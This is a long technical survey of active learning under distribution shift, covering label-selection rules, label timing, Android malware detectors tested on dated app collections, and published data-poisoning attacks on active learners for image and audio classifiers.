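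POAL, the method of Zhan and colleagues, scores each candidate batch on the entropy of its items and on how close they lie to the labelled data, measured relative to the spread of each labelled cluster. Adding the two scores would require a weight, and the right weight depends on how much of the pool is irrelevant, which nobody knows in advance. POAL instead generates random batches and discards any batch that another one beats on both scores. Suppose three batches have entropy and closeness scores of (9, 4), (7, 7) and (6, 5). POAL discards the third because the second beats it on both scores, but keeps the first two because neither beats the other on both. Zhan and colleagues report that the method worked with both classical models and neural networks.

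In the POAL experiments, the annotator marks an irrelevant item as "OOD", which uses up labelling budget without adding the item to the training set. POAL suits a pool that contains irrelevant items, but it's a poor fit for a deployed model that has to learn new classes, because POAL would tend to avoid examples of those classes too.

### A pool with the wrong mix of classes

Factories often store only the pictures that seem to show a defect, because they can't keep everything. Defects are then far more common in the pool than on the production line. *Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift*, whose main result on label shift appeared above, reproduced this situation with pictures of diseased potato leaves and steel plates. The researchers cut the pictures into patches and trained a model to mark the faulty pixels. They varied the share of faulty patches from 5 to 100%,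 separately for the pool and the test set. Each pool held 4,300 patches, and the model received labels for 860 of them over ten rounds. They repeated every run 15 times.

When only 5% of the potato pool was faulty, entropy sampling beat random selection by 0.344 in F1, roughly tripling the score, and core-set beat it by 0.324. When the whole pool was faulty, the gains were only 0.008 for entropy and 0.015 for core-set. Entropy did well in the first case because the model was least certain around the edges of defects, which led it to the rare class. About 20% of the patches it picked were faulty, compared with 5% of the pool. Once a fifth of the pool had been labelled, entropy sampling had found about three quarters of all the faulty patches.

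Label shift hardly changed these advantages, but it lowered every method's score. The table shows the share of F1 that models trained on potato leaves lost when only 5% of test patches were faulty, compared with their F1 on a test set that matched the pool.

| Faulty share of pool | Loss with entropy | Loss with random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.7% | 8.4% |
| 50% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| 75% | 34.1% | 35.1% |
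| 95% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| 100% | 51.6% | 50.2% |

The opposite shift, with defects more common in use than in the pool, barely lowered F1. Much of this asymmetry comes from how F1 is calculated. Suppose a detector catches 90% of faulty patches and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones. On 1,000 faulty and 1,000 healthy patches, it raises 900 correct alarms and 50 false ones, for an F1 of 0.92. On 100 faulty and 1,900 healthy patches, it raises 90 correct alarms and 95 false ones, and its F1 drops to 0.63, although its detection and false-alarm rates are unchanged. The researchers scored the same trained models on every test mix, so the F1 losses they report arise in this way. The extra false alarms are still a problem for a factory. With an entirely faulty pool and 5% faults in use, F1 fell to 0.40 on potato leaves and 0.14 on steel, whatever the selection rule. One remedy the researchers recommend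 is to change which pictures the factory stores.

Two results qualify the favourable findings for entropy. A rule called Galaxy, designed to balance the classes, did worse than random choice in half the settings. It selects items near the boundary between predicted classes, and in a pool rich in defects those items may tend to be healthy. In a second version of the potato data, the researchers shrank whole pictures and counted small blemishes as healthy. Active selection helped there only in the early rounds, when defects were rare in the pool, and had no advantage by the end. Because this version both changed the pictures and made the labels ambiguous, it's hard to say which change removed the gain.

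### When to request labels

When data arrive as a stream rather than in a fixed pool, the operator has to decide when to use the labelling budget as well as what to label, and labels are more useful at some times than at others.

Cottart, Ballet and colleagues (2026), in *Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested selection under shift on OpenLORIS-Object, a set of pictures for testing robot vision. The pictures arrived in 12 stages, covering three levels of difficulty for each of lighting, obstruction, pixel corruption and clutter. They removed 50 to 80% of the pictures of the rarer objects. A large pretrained network turned each picture into features, and a small classifier learned from those features without being told when a new stage began.

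Each weight in the classifier is either +1 or −1, and the training method, BiMU, stores a probability for each value. Drawing the weights ten times from these probabilities gives ten versions of the classifier. The disagreement score for a picture is the share of versions that differ from the most common answer, so if seven of the ten answer "cup", the score is 0.3. The system requests a label whenever the score reaches a fixed threshold, and it learns only from the pictures selected this way.

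The classifier reached 88.70% accuracy with labels for 3.1% of the stream, and 87.76% when it learned from every picture. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so the two methods did about equally well. With labels for 4.0% of the stream, accuracy reached 90.91%. Most of the gain came from rare objects, which make up a larger part of the training data when the system skips pictures of common ones.

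The system's label requests clustered after each change. On average, 46% fell in the first quarter of a stage and 13% in the last, compared with 25% in each if they had been spread evenly. Cottart and colleagues write that "most" updates come shortly after the shift, but the first quarter's share was a little under half.

They also tried a controller that adjusts the threshold to keep the labelling rate on target. At its strictest setting, with a 3% target, accuracy was only 73.90%, about 15 points lower than with the fixed threshold, which used almost the same number of labels. A likely reason is that the controller's formula, at that setting, drops the threshold to zero whenever the labelling rate is below target and raises it too high for any picture to be selected whenever the rate is above, so the labels go to whatever arrives at roughly regular intervals. A looser setting let the labelling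 rate rise to 3.96% and reached 90.79% accuracy. The difference between the two settings reflects both better timing and the selection of uncertain pictures, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

Cottart and colleagues note that the disagreement score can miss a change like the newsletter reader's loss of interest, because the model versions may keep agreeing with one another and the system may never request a label.

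*WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) treats when to request labels as a separate decision. It studies test-time adaptation, in which a deployed model updates itself on the unlabelled inputs it has to classify. The usual method makes the model's predictions more confident, which works for mild shifts but can reinforce mistakes over a long stream. Active test-time adaptation adds a few human labels to correct this. Earlier active methods requested labels from every batch, whereas WISE-ATTA can skip batches.

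The method counts the confident predictions in each batch and requests a label when the count is high compared with recent batches. This reverses the logic of uncertainty sampling. Huzaifa and colleagues reason that a single label helps more when the model already handles most of the batch well, because updates on a batch full of uncertain predictions are noisy. A pacing rule lowers the threshold when the method has requested fewer labels than planned and raises it when it has requested more.

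The researchers tested the method on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 types of artificial corruption, such as blur, fog and noise, at the highest severity. With one label for every 128 images, the error over a continuous stream was 54.2%, compared with 54.9% when the labelled batches were evenly spaced or random. When the researchers reset the model before each new corruption, the error was 52.3% with the method, 53.8% with even spacing and 53.6% with random batches. The method's timing of the labelled batches therefore reduced the error by about one percentage point.

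Labels seem to matter most when errors have time to build up. The best label-free method had an error of 56.9% on the continuous stream, so labels clearly helped there. With resets, its error was 52.0%, slightly better than WISE-ATTA at one label per 128 images and only 0.4 points worse than WISE-ATTA at twice that budget.

WISE-ATTA also used more of its labels early in the stream, especially on a set of sketches, where the labelling rate fell steadily. This agrees with Cottart and colleagues' finding, since the stream begins with the change from photographs to sketches. However, Cottart and colleagues' system requests labels when its versions disagree, whereas WISE-ATTA requests them when its predictions are confident. Huzaifa and colleagues explain the early requests by saying that the model is then least suited to the new data, which fits poorly with a rule that favours confident batches.

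### Which images to label during adaptation

Once WISE-ATTA has chosen a batch, it labels one image in it. It compares the model's current probabilities $p$ for each image with the probabilities $\bar p$ from a slowly updated average of recent versions of the model, and picks the image with the largest distance between them, called the drift:

$$d = \lVert p - \bar p \rVert_2$$

Suppose the averaged model gives an image probabilities of (0.40, 0.45, 0.15) and the current one gives (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). The drift is 0.39 because the model's prediction for this image is changing. A photograph too blurred to classify may get (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) from both versions, which gives it higher entropy than the first image but zero drift.

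Huzaifa and colleagues found that the images with the highest entropy were mostly blurred. The model's predictions for them were barely changing, and labelling one of them did little to improve the model. Selecting by maximum entropy performed worst of the three rules compared in that analysis, while selecting by drift tended to pick images of moderate entropy. At one label per batch, WISE-ATTA's error on the continuous stream was 53.3%, against 54.6% for the best earlier method with the same budget and 53.7% for one that used three labels per batch. These comparisons were with other active rules, and the random baseline in the timing experiments chose batches at random, not images, so it remains unclear how much drift improves on choosing an image at random.

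In *TAPS*, Sarkar, Chakrabartty and Bhanja (2025) found some benefit from selecting high-entropy images in a related setting. They adapted CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, on a stream of images arriving one at a time. Their system requests a label when an image's entropy is far enough above the running average, with a labelling budget of 5%. In a side experiment on four image collections, this rule beat random selection. But the whole system averaged 63.64% accuracy on four shifted versions of ImageNet, against 63.42% for a method that used no labels. Sarkar and colleagues attribute the small gain to memory limits, which allowed the system to keep as few as 75 labelled images. A 10% budget did worse than 5%, probably because new images replaced old ones before the model had learned from them.

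The two papers don't contradict each other, because selecting by entropy can work better than selecting at random and still work worse than selecting by drift. They suggest that labelling the most uncertain items is a poor choice when each label produces only one small update.

### Labels for a model that can abstain

Many deployed systems can pass a doubtful case to a person. For these systems, new labels should make the model more accurate and make its confidence a better guide to when it's wrong. *ASPEST* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) pursues both goals. It retrains the model on labels for a few of the shifted items, then lets it abstain on any of the others where its confidence is low.

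In the most dramatic test, a network trained on handwritten digits had to read house numbers from photographs. Its accuracy was 99.40% on handwriting and 24.68% on house numbers. With labels for 1,000 of the roughly 26,000 test images, margin sampling raised accuracy on house numbers to 82.26%, core-set to 59.98% and ASPEST to 89.20%. When allowed to abstain, the ASPEST model met a 90% accuracy target on the images it answered and left about 5% to people.

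Chen and colleagues found that uncertainty sampling tended to produce an accurate but overconfident model, while diversity sampling produced a less accurate one without the overconfidence. ASPEST picks items by margin and averages the predictions of many saved versions of five networks. It then trains the networks further on the model's own predictions (pseudo-labels), which it keeps as probabilities so that uncertain predictions aren't treated as certain.

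The comparison with random selection is more informative than the headline result. The table shows the percentage of unlabelled test items that each system could answer with 80% accuracy after 500 labels. The three tasks use clip art (after training on photographs), Amazon reviews, and tabular product data.

| Model and selection rule | Clip art | Reviews | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, random | 25.6 | 13.7 | 63.6 |
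| One network, entropy | 25.4 | 5.6 | 67.8 |
| One network, BADGE | 27.8 | 22.6 | 67.2 |
| Five networks, random | 30.8 | 34.4 | 70.7 |
| Five networks, entropy | 29.1 | 31.7 | 75.7 |
| Five networks, BADGE | 30.2 | 32.2 | 73.2 |
| ASPEST | **37.4** | **38.4** | **77.9** |

On all three tasks, five networks trained with labels for randomly chosen items did better than one network with any selection rule that Chen and colleagues tried. The single-network figures for reviews are very noisy, though, varying by around ten points between runs for some rules. With five networks, entropy and BADGE did worse than random choice on clip art and reviews and better only on products. ASPEST's lead also depends heavily on training. On the house numbers with 100 labels, it lost its entire advantage over five networks with margin sampling when it was run without training on pseudo-labels. An operator with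 a small budget might therefore gain more from better training than from a better selection rule.

### What simulated shifts and annotators leave out

Artificial corruption makes experiments easier to control. Researchers know when each corruption starts and how severe it is, and they know the correct label for every image because adding fog, for example, doesn't change the object shown. They can also repeat the same stream with different selection rules. Corrupted images are therefore good evidence of how a rule responds to covariate shift and which of two rules responds better under the same conditions.

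These tests contain no new classes and no changes in what the labels mean. The corruptions in WISE-ATTA's tests also arrive one at a time, and Huzaifa and colleagues acknowledge that real batches may mix several shifts. The size of a gain may not carry over to natural shifts. With resets, well-timed labels beat evenly spaced ones by 1.5 points on corrupted photographs. For the same type of network, the advantage averaged only 0.3 points across artistic renditions, sketches and unusually difficult photographs, although it was 0.9 for a different network.

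The simulated annotator is even less realistic. It answers at once, costs the same for every item, and always returns the stored label. Human annotators probably make more mistakes on the items that an uncertainty rule selects than on random ones, because an image that confuses the model will sometimes confuse a person too. If so, a simulation that returns correct labels for both overstates the advantage of active selection. It can still show that a rule fails even with correct labels, as it did in visual question answering, but a success shows only what the rule could achieve if the labels were right. Chen and colleagues warn that their system could absorb mistakes or biases from its annotators.

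Huzaifa and colleagues tested one departure from the ideal, late labels. With a vision transformer classifying sketches, the error was 58.0% when labels arrived instantly, 67.9% when they arrived 50 batches late, and 93.0% when they arrived 200 batches late, about a quarter of the stream. With no labels the error was about 67%, so late labels were worse than none. By the time a label arrived, the model had changed too much for the correction to fit. For the other network they tried, delay raised the error on the same sketches by less than two points. A delay of 200 batches is 12,800 images, and a busy service might process that many before an annotator opens the first one.

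### Whether selection beats random choice

The rarity of useful items explains more of the disagreement between these studies than the size of the shift does. In the experiments on leaves and steel, the researchers varied the shift over a wide range, and the advantage over random selection stayed almost flat but depended on how rare the useful items were. When useful items are common, random selection already finds plenty of them. Cottart and colleagues also found that rarity mattered in a test with animal pictures and no shift, where selecting 11% of the labels by disagreement raised accuracy on rare animals by 41 points over random selection.

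Selecting rare items doesn't help if the model can't learn from them. In visual question answering, selection methods chose unanswerable questions for labelling, and the model learned nothing from them. The most uncertain images in WISE-ATTA's tests may have had the same problem to a lesser degree.

The quality of the uncertainty estimate also matters. When Cottart and colleagues applied the same disagreement rule to the same robot-vision stream with an older training method, BayesBiNN, the rule did worse than random selection. But in another test on the same collection, BayesBiNN separated an unfamiliar kind of object from familiar ones almost perfectly. This fits the theoretical argument that detecting unfamiliar data and choosing which examples are useful to label are different problems.

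Some reported gains don't show whether active learning beats random selection. *Shift Guided Active Learning* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) addresses shifts that arise within and between rounds of selection, and reports accuracy 3.28 points above earlier active learning methods. An improvement over those methods means little in a setting where they do worse than random selection.

An operator can't tell in advance which of these conditions holds for a new pool. Using part of the labelling budget on randomly chosen items would help to find out, because the operator could then compare a model trained on those items with one trained on the same number of actively selected items.

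## Tests on dated malware: does requesting labels keep a detector accurate?

Researchers have documented how a classifier's accuracy changes over time, and how new labels affect it, better in malware detection than in any other setting. Scanning services record when they first saw each program, so researchers can test a detector on several years of programs in order. The drift is also real, unlike artificial fog added to photographs. Software firms release new kinds of harmless apps, and malware authors add functions, write new programs and disguise old ones to get past detectors. Labels are also scarce. *CITADEL* (Haque, Kamol and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that more than 300,000 new malicious Android programs appear each month and that one analyst can review about 80 programs a day.

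### How a monthly replay works

Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, ran the replays that later work on Android malware builds on. They used about 320,000 apps from 2012 to 2018 in the APIGraph collection and about 100,000 from 2019 to 2021 in AndroZoo. A tenth of the apps in each collection are malicious. The model classifies an app without running it, using a long list of yes-or-no features, such as whether the app requests a particular permission, calls a particular system function or contains a particular network address.

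The researchers train a first model on one year of labelled apps and use the next six months to choose the training settings. Each month after that, the model classifies the month's apps, the acquisition function picks some of them, and the researchers reveal the labels of those apps and retrain. They then test the updated model on the following month. The reported score is the average over all test months, 66 for APIGraph and 18 for AndroZoo.

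Without updates, a detector's F1 score on APIGraph fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. Over the whole period, a model trained once missed 38% of the malware on average.

### A model that measures similarity

The best earlier method in Chen and colleagues' comparison was uncertainty sampling with a support vector machine (SVM), a simple classifier that here separates malicious from benign apps with a flat boundary. Their own method changes both the model and the acquisition function.

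The model has two parts. An encoder turns each app into a point, and a small classifier labels the point as malicious or benign. Training pushes the points towards three arrangements, where $m$ is a fixed distance:

- two malicious apps from the same family (a group of related programs) should lie as close together as possible
- two benign apps, or two malicious apps from different families, should lie within $m$ of each other
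- a benign app and a malicious app should lie at least $2m$ apart

Training that compares pairs of examples in this way is called contrastive learning. Earlier contrastive methods for malware treated apps from two different malware families as no more alike than a malicious app and a benign one. When a new family appeared, about half of its apps landed in or near the benign region. Under the three-level arrangement, apps from the same new family landed among the other malware.

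The acquisition function, called pseudo loss, asks how badly a new app would violate these arrangements if the model's prediction for it were right. It finds the app's nearest neighbours in the training set and computes

$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{j \in P}\max(0,\,d_j - m) \;+\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N}\max(0,\,2m - d_j)$$

where $d_j$ is the distance to neighbour $j$, $P$ contains the neighbours whose true label matches the prediction, and $N$ contains the others. The full score adds a term for the classifier's own uncertainty.

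Suppose $m = 1$ and the model classifies an app as benign. Two of its neighbours are benign, at distances 0.8 and 1.2, and two are malicious, at 0.9 and 1.1. The first sum averages 0 and 0.2 to give 0.1, the second averages 1.1 and 0.9 to give 1, and the score is their total, 1.1. An app whose neighbours are all close and match its predicted label scores zero. If the neighbours match but are all 1.8 away, the score is 0.8. So the score rises both when the neighbours' labels conflict and when the app is far from anything in the training set.

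That second property may explain what happened in June 2014, when a ransomware family called Mecor accounted for 47% of the malware that the detectors missed. Both the SVM and the new model missed every Mecor app that month. Pseudo loss selected some of them for labelling, and the new model's F1 recovered from 0.83 to 0.94 by July. Uncertainty sampling with the SVM never selected any, probably because the SVM misclassified them with high confidence and so gave them low uncertainty scores. The SVM's F1 stayed low for the rest of the year.

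### What the labels bought

With 200 labels a month on APIGraph, the new method missed 9% of malware, compared with 14% for the SVM, and raised false alarms on 0.48% of benign apps instead of 0.86%. It needed only 50 labels a month to reach an average F1 of 89%, which the best baseline reached with 400.

The eightfold saving in labels overstates the improvement on APIGraph, where F1 barely depends on the labelling budget. The SVM's F1 rose only from 87.7% with 50 labels a month to 89.0% with 400, so a lead of 1.5 points at 50 labels was enough for a large saving. On AndroZoo, the lead at 50 labels was 16.5 points.

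Much of the improvement came from the new model rather than from the choice of apps to label. On APIGraph with 200 labels a month, the SVM with uncertainty sampling had an F1 of 88.5%. Replacing the SVM with the new model, while still selecting by uncertainty, raised F1 to 91.5%. Selecting by pseudo loss instead raised it to 92.7%.

Haque and colleagues later reran the method on AndroZoo and got much lower scores than the original. So did Han, Wang and colleagues in *ALPHA* (June 2026), whose own method appears below.

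| Labels per month | F1, Chen and colleagues | F1, rerun by Haque and colleagues | F1, rerun by Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 79.9 | 69.5 | 69.0 |
| 100 | 80.1 | 70.7 | 72.3 |
| 200 | 80.5 | 73.6 | 74.1 |
| 400 | 85.8 | 75.5 | 76.0 |

Haque and colleagues kept the apps from the six tuning months out of all later retraining, which may explain some of the gap. The two reruns agree closely, so their figures are probably more reliable than the original's. The method still beat the SVM in both, although in Haque and colleagues' rerun its lead shrank from 11.5 points at 50 labels to under 5 at 400. On APIGraph, both reruns came within about a point of the original at 400 labels.

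### How CADE and Transcendent score an app

A drift detector flags items unlike the training data. Chen and colleagues tested two of the best-known drift detectors for malware, CADE and Transcendent, as acquisition functions.

CADE also trains an encoder by contrastive learning, but with one level of similarity, treating two apps from the same family as alike and all other pairs as different. It then scores a new app by its distance from the nearest known family, adjusted for how spread out that family is. An app three units from the centre of a tight family therefore scores higher than an app the same distance from the centre of a widely spread one. The operator labels the apps with the highest scores.

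Transcendent compares the new app with apps whose labels are known. It first uses a nonconformity measure to score how poorly each app fits a class. If the model calls the new app malicious, its credibility is the share of known malicious apps that fit the malicious class worse than it does. Its confidence is one minus the credibility it would have under the opposite label.

Suppose a new app fits the malicious class better than 30 of 1,000 known malicious apps do, and fits the benign class better than 20 of 1,000 known benign apps do. Its credibility is 0.03 and its confidence is 1 − 0.02, or 0.98. The app fits neither class well, as one would expect of something new. An app with a credibility of 0.40 and a confidence of 0.65 fits both classes passably, so it is ambiguous but familiar. Transcendent was designed to use these numbers to decide when to refuse to classify an app. Chen and colleagues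 used them as an acquisition function, labelling the apps with the lowest credibility or the lowest product of credibility and confidence.

Neither CADE nor Transcendent chose labels better than plain uncertainty did. With an SVM and 200 labels a month on APIGraph, the original version of CADE scored 84.5%, Transcendent's credibility rule 88.2%, and uncertainty 88.5%. When the researchers used their new contrastive model with each rule, credibility reached 91.0% and uncertainty 91.5%. One reason may be that the model can already classify some unfamiliar apps correctly.

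### The same method over twelve years

APIGraph covers seven years. *LAMDA* (2025), a benchmark that several of CITADEL's authors helped to build, covers 2013 to 2025 except for 2015, with more than a million apps and 1,380 malware families. Haque and colleagues ran Chen and colleagues' method on both, with 400 labels a month. It scored 92.4% on APIGraph and 43% on LAMDA. It scored 30% on a sample of LAMDA's apps described with a different set of features, called MaMaDroid.

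The method's 43% F1 on LAMDA came from calling almost everything malicious, not from a gradual decline. It missed only 2.5% of malware but raised false alarms on about 90% of benign apps. A program that called every app malicious would have an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$ in a month where the malware share is $p$. Based on LAMDA's yearly counts, that program would average roughly 48% over the test period. The SVM with uncertainty sampling failed in the same way, with false alarms on 92% of benign apps, so contrastive learning was not the only cause. Before any updates, Chen and colleagues' model had made the opposite mistake on LAMDA, missing 83.5% of malware with few false alarms. Haque and colleagues attribute the false alarms to poor generalisation, but that doesn't explain why monthly labels would change a model that missed most malware into one that flagged most benign apps.

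LAMDA differs from APIGraph in its share of malware as well as its length. Malware makes up half of LAMDA's first year, 15% of 2023 and under 2% of 2024, and the 2025 data contain only 23 malicious apps among 44,663. As in the factory example, a smaller share of malware lowers F1, so some of the low average comes from the mix of apps in the last years. The 30% on MaMaDroid features is harder to attribute to the mix, since malware there stays at a tenth of the apps until 2024. The features themselves may be the cause, because every method in the comparison did badly with them.

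CITADEL, Haque and colleagues' own method, starts with labels for 40% of the first year's apps and also learns from the unlabelled ones through pseudo-labels. During training it randomly flips a few of each app's features so that the model doesn't rely too heavily on any one. Its acquisition function adds three scores, which favour apps with a small margin, low confidence, and a large distance from the nearest labelled app. Since margin and confidence measure the same thing when there are only two classes, the function in effect counts uncertainty twice.

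| Labels per month | LAMDA, Chen and colleagues' method | LAMDA, CITADEL | MaMaDroid features, Chen and colleagues' method | MaMaDroid features, CITADEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 22.0 | 30.9 |
| 100 | 38.5 | 73.8 | 26.3 | 37.6 |
| 200 | 41.0 | 75.4 | 28.0 | 40.8 |
| 400 | 43.0 | 77.7 | 30.0 | 44.9 |

On APIGraph, CITADEL was only about a point ahead. Its score there rose from 90.1% with 50 labels to 93.5% with 400, and on AndroZoo it rose from 72.7% to 82.7%. With a score of 77.7% on LAMDA, it still missed 24% of malware and raised false alarms on 2.3% of benign apps.

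Haque and colleagues also ran CITADEL with labels for randomly chosen samples, a comparison that Chen and colleagues did not report. The budget was 400 labels a month, and the figures are F1 scores.

| How the labels were chosen | APIGraph | LAMDA | MaMaDroid features |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 67.2 | 30.9 | 26.2 |
| Random | 79.9 | 36.1 | 27.8 |
| Smallest margin | 92.3 | 75.7 | 42.7 |
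| Largest distance | 92.1 | 75.3 | 43.1 |
| Combined score | 93.0 | 77.0 | 44.6 |

These are much larger gains over random choice than most of the benchmark experiments found. On LAMDA, 400 labels a month added 5 points when picked at random and about 45 when chosen by a rule. The choice between sensible rules hardly mattered, since margin and distance scored within half a point of each other on all three. One possible reason for the large gains is that apps from the particular malware families the model currently gets wrong are rare, so a random sample would mostly miss them. The rarity of malware overall can't be the main reason, because malware made up more than a third of LAMDA's apps in most years.

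### When the choice of rule matters

Han and colleagues suspected that the APIGraph dataset was too easy to show which methods were better. They measured how many later apps fall where the training data have almost none, and how much the density of apps has changed elsewhere. By both measures, AndroZoo drifts about 2.4 times as much as APIGraph. On APIGraph, the acquisition functions they compared generally scored within about one F1 point of each other, and several published improvements on that dataset are no larger.

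Their method, ALPHA, starts from a theoretical bound that splits the error on new data into parts, and addresses three of those parts in separate stages. The first stage finds apps in regions with very few training apps, clusters them, and requests a label for the app at the centre of each cluster. The second stage requests labels for apps on which slightly different versions of the classifier would disagree. If a share $q$ of the versions call an app malicious, two versions drawn at random disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is 0.5 when the versions split evenly and 0.18 when nine in ten agree. The third stage requests no labels but gives more weight to training apps that resemble many of the new ones, which is a form of the importance weighting described earlier.

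On AndroZoo with the raw features, ALPHA reached an F1 of 64.6% with 50 labels a month, compared with 53.6% for uncertainty sampling. With 400 labels a month, the scores were 69.2% and 59.9%. The gain depended on the reweighting that corrects for which apps had become common. When Han and colleagues removed it and kept only ALPHA's choice of apps, ALPHA scored below plain uncertainty sampling at all four label budgets they tried.

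Better features removed most of the advantage over uncertainty sampling. With features from Chen and colleagues' encoder and 50 labels a month, uncertainty sampling scored 68.4%, pseudo loss 69.0% and ALPHA 70.0%, though ALPHA's result varied by about five points between runs. With 400 labels, the three were within half a point. An operator who can make only one improvement should probably improve the encoder before the acquisition function. Uncertainty sampling is also much faster to compute, taking a tenth of a second per round on one large test, against about five minutes for pseudo loss.

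Updating more often also helps. Han and colleagues also tested yearly updates on APIGraph. With the raw features and uncertainty sampling, 400 labels once a year gave an F1 of 80.9%, whereas 50 labels every month, or 600 a year, gave 88.2%. Part of the difference comes from the extra labels, but going from 200 to 400 labels a year had made no difference. A model updated yearly has to classify apps up to twelve months newer than its latest training data.

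Retraining on a fixed schedule may still be wasteful when the data changes little. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared regular retraining with retraining only when a statistical test found a change in the data. Retraining only after a detected change was only slightly less accurate and needed fewer retrainings. The experiments did not use active learning, so they don't show whether using the test to time retraining would also reduce the number of labels needed.

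### Starting with few labels

Chen and colleagues assume that every app in the first year has a label. Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues (2026), in *SEED*, tested what happens when only 20% do. They measured performance each month by the area under the precision–recall curve, which covers every possible alarm threshold, and averaged the monthly values. The results can't be compared directly with F1 scores.

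With only a fifth of the early labels, the score of Chen and colleagues' method fell from 0.795 to 0.613 on BODMAS, a collection of Windows programs, and from 0.879 to 0.780 on AndroZoo. SEED scored 0.810 and 0.855 with the same fifth. Averaged over several monthly labelling budgets, SEED improved on Chen and colleagues' method with the same partial labels by 40% on BODMAS and 14% on AndroZoo. The two were about equal on APIGraph. SEED trains the model to represent each unlabelled program like a similar labelled one, so it relies less on knowing malware families.

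Counterintuitively, SEED requests labels for the programs closest to its stored examples, with half the budget for those nearest the benign examples and half for those nearest the malicious ones. Amalapuram and colleagues first tried labelling the farthest programs, but most of them were benign, and the model became biased towards the benign class and detected new malware less well. Performance recovered when they switched to the closest programs. Favouring distant apps had worked well for CITADEL, which measures distance to the single nearest labelled app, whereas SEED averages it over all stored examples of a class. The two systems also train differently, so it's unclear which difference reverses the result. Preferring familiar programs risks leaving the first members of a new malware family unlabelled.

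### What the replays leave out

The labelling budgets are realistic, since one analyst labelling 80 programs a day can produce 400 labels in five working days. But the pools are unrealistically small. APIGraph has about 3,800 apps in an average month, so 400 labels cover about a tenth of them. The same number would cover about one in 750 of the new malicious programs that Haque and colleagues count each month, even with benign apps excluded. A larger pool also contains more unusual programs for an acquisition function to select.

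In a replay, the correct label is available immediately. The researchers take it from the verdict given years later by VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines. Chen and colleagues assume that these verdicts converge on the truth over time. An analyst in June 2014 did not have these later verdicts, and antivirus vendors can take weeks to agree on a new variant. Amalapuram and colleagues tried waiting 1, 3 or 11 months before storing newly labelled programs for repeated training. Waiting limits the spread of early mistakes but makes the model slower to learn about new threats.

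If antivirus vendors consistently mistake a type of app for malware, the mistake is in both the training and test labels, so a model that repeats it is scored as correct. For the AndroZoo collection, Chen and colleagues chose malware that more than 15 antivirus engines had flagged and benign apps that none had. This leaves out apps flagged by 1 to 15 engines, which are harder to classify and likely to be among those that an uncertainty rule would send to an analyst. The dates are also approximate, because researchers usually don't know when a malicious program was written and instead use the date it was collected or last modified.

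The largest omission from these tests is an attacker who adapts to the detector. Malware writers designed the apps in these archives to evade the scanners of their day. They could not probe the model being tested, see which apps it sent to analysts, or design apps for it to select. Chen and colleagues warn that an attacker could submit apps with high pseudo loss, wait for analysts to label them correctly, and so gradually shift the model's decision boundary until other malware gets through. They call defending active learning against this an open problem.

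## Laboratory attacks that exploit the choice of what to label

A customer who puts a sticker on an apple to corrupt the self-checkout model succeeds only if three conditions are met. The photograph has to be among the few that the operator sends for labelling, the annotator has to give it the label the customer wants, and retraining on it has to change how the model treats other stickered goods. *Double-Cross Attacks* (Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher, 2021) sets out these conditions for attacks on active learning in general. A change that helps with one can hurt another. For example, a bold pattern is easy for a model to learn but also easy for an annotator to notice.

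Brad Miller, Alex Kantchelian and colleagues posed the problem in *Adversarial Active Learning* (2014). They pointed out that an attacker could steer the learner towards items that teach it nothing or make it worse, and the operator would pay to label them. Müller and Böttinger report in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* (2021) that Miller and colleagues also poisoned simple linear classifiers, using items that the learner selected with high probability. Later attacks have targeted neural networks.

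### Different pictures with the same features

Müller and Böttinger attack a common shortcut for small datasets. The operator takes a large pretrained network, freezes its parameters, and uses it to turn each picture or recording into a list of features, then trains a small classifier on those features. Many of these feature extractors are public, so the attacker in this study knows which one the operator uses. The attacker doesn't know the small classifier or the acquisition function, and can't influence the annotators.

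The attacker alters pictures of many classes so slightly that a person still sees a dog or a ship, but the extractor gives them all nearly identical features. The annotator labels them correctly. The small classifier then receives nearly identical features with ten different labels, and the best it can do is give each class a probability of one tenth. That prediction has an entropy of $\ln 10$, or about 2.30, the highest possible with ten classes. The altered pictures left in the pool have the same features and so the same entropy, which is why uncertainty sampling keeps choosing them. Labelling more of them doesn't reduce the uncertainty, because the new labels conflict too.

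In each test, the learner started with 20 clean labelled items and chose 500 more by entropy from a pool that contained 500 poisoned ones. The small classifier had one or two layers. The figures are percentages.

| Data and classifier | Poisoned items chosen | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL photographs, one layer | 100.0 | 86.2 | 34.7 |
| STL photographs, two layers | 86.0 | 84.4 | 70.0 |
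| CIFAR-10 photographs, one layer | 100.0 | 43.2 | 26.7 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, two layers | 83.2 | 42.8 | 34.1 |
| Spoken commands, one layer | 100.0 | 25.2 | 14.3 |
| Spoken commands, two layers | 99.8 | 26.3 | 14.1 |

In the best-known result, accuracy on STL fell from 86% to 34%. The learner used its whole labelling budget on poisoned photographs, although they made up only about an eighth of the pool. On CIFAR-10, poisoned images made up 1.3% of the pool, and the one-layer classifier again chose all 500 of them.

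Much of the damage may come from the wasted labels rather than from what the model learned from the poisoned items. With one layer, the STL classifier had only its original 20 clean photographs to learn from. With two layers, it chose 430 poisoned photographs and 70 clean ones, which gave it 90 clean photographs in all, and it reached 70%. An operator would probably notice either result, because a model should not perform this badly after receiving 500 new labels. The attack sabotages the model but gives the attacker no control over particular predictions.

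Retraining the extractor along with the classifier stopped the attack completely. The extractor then learns from the labelled poisoned pictures to tell them apart, which removes the collision. But the extractor for photographs has more than 25 million parameters, and training it takes more labels than the operator has at the start. Retraining also takes far more computation and may cause overfitting on a small dataset. Müller and Böttinger conclude that operators can use this defence only in later rounds, and that until then the attacker can fill the training set with poison.

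### Learning a trigger from the model's answers

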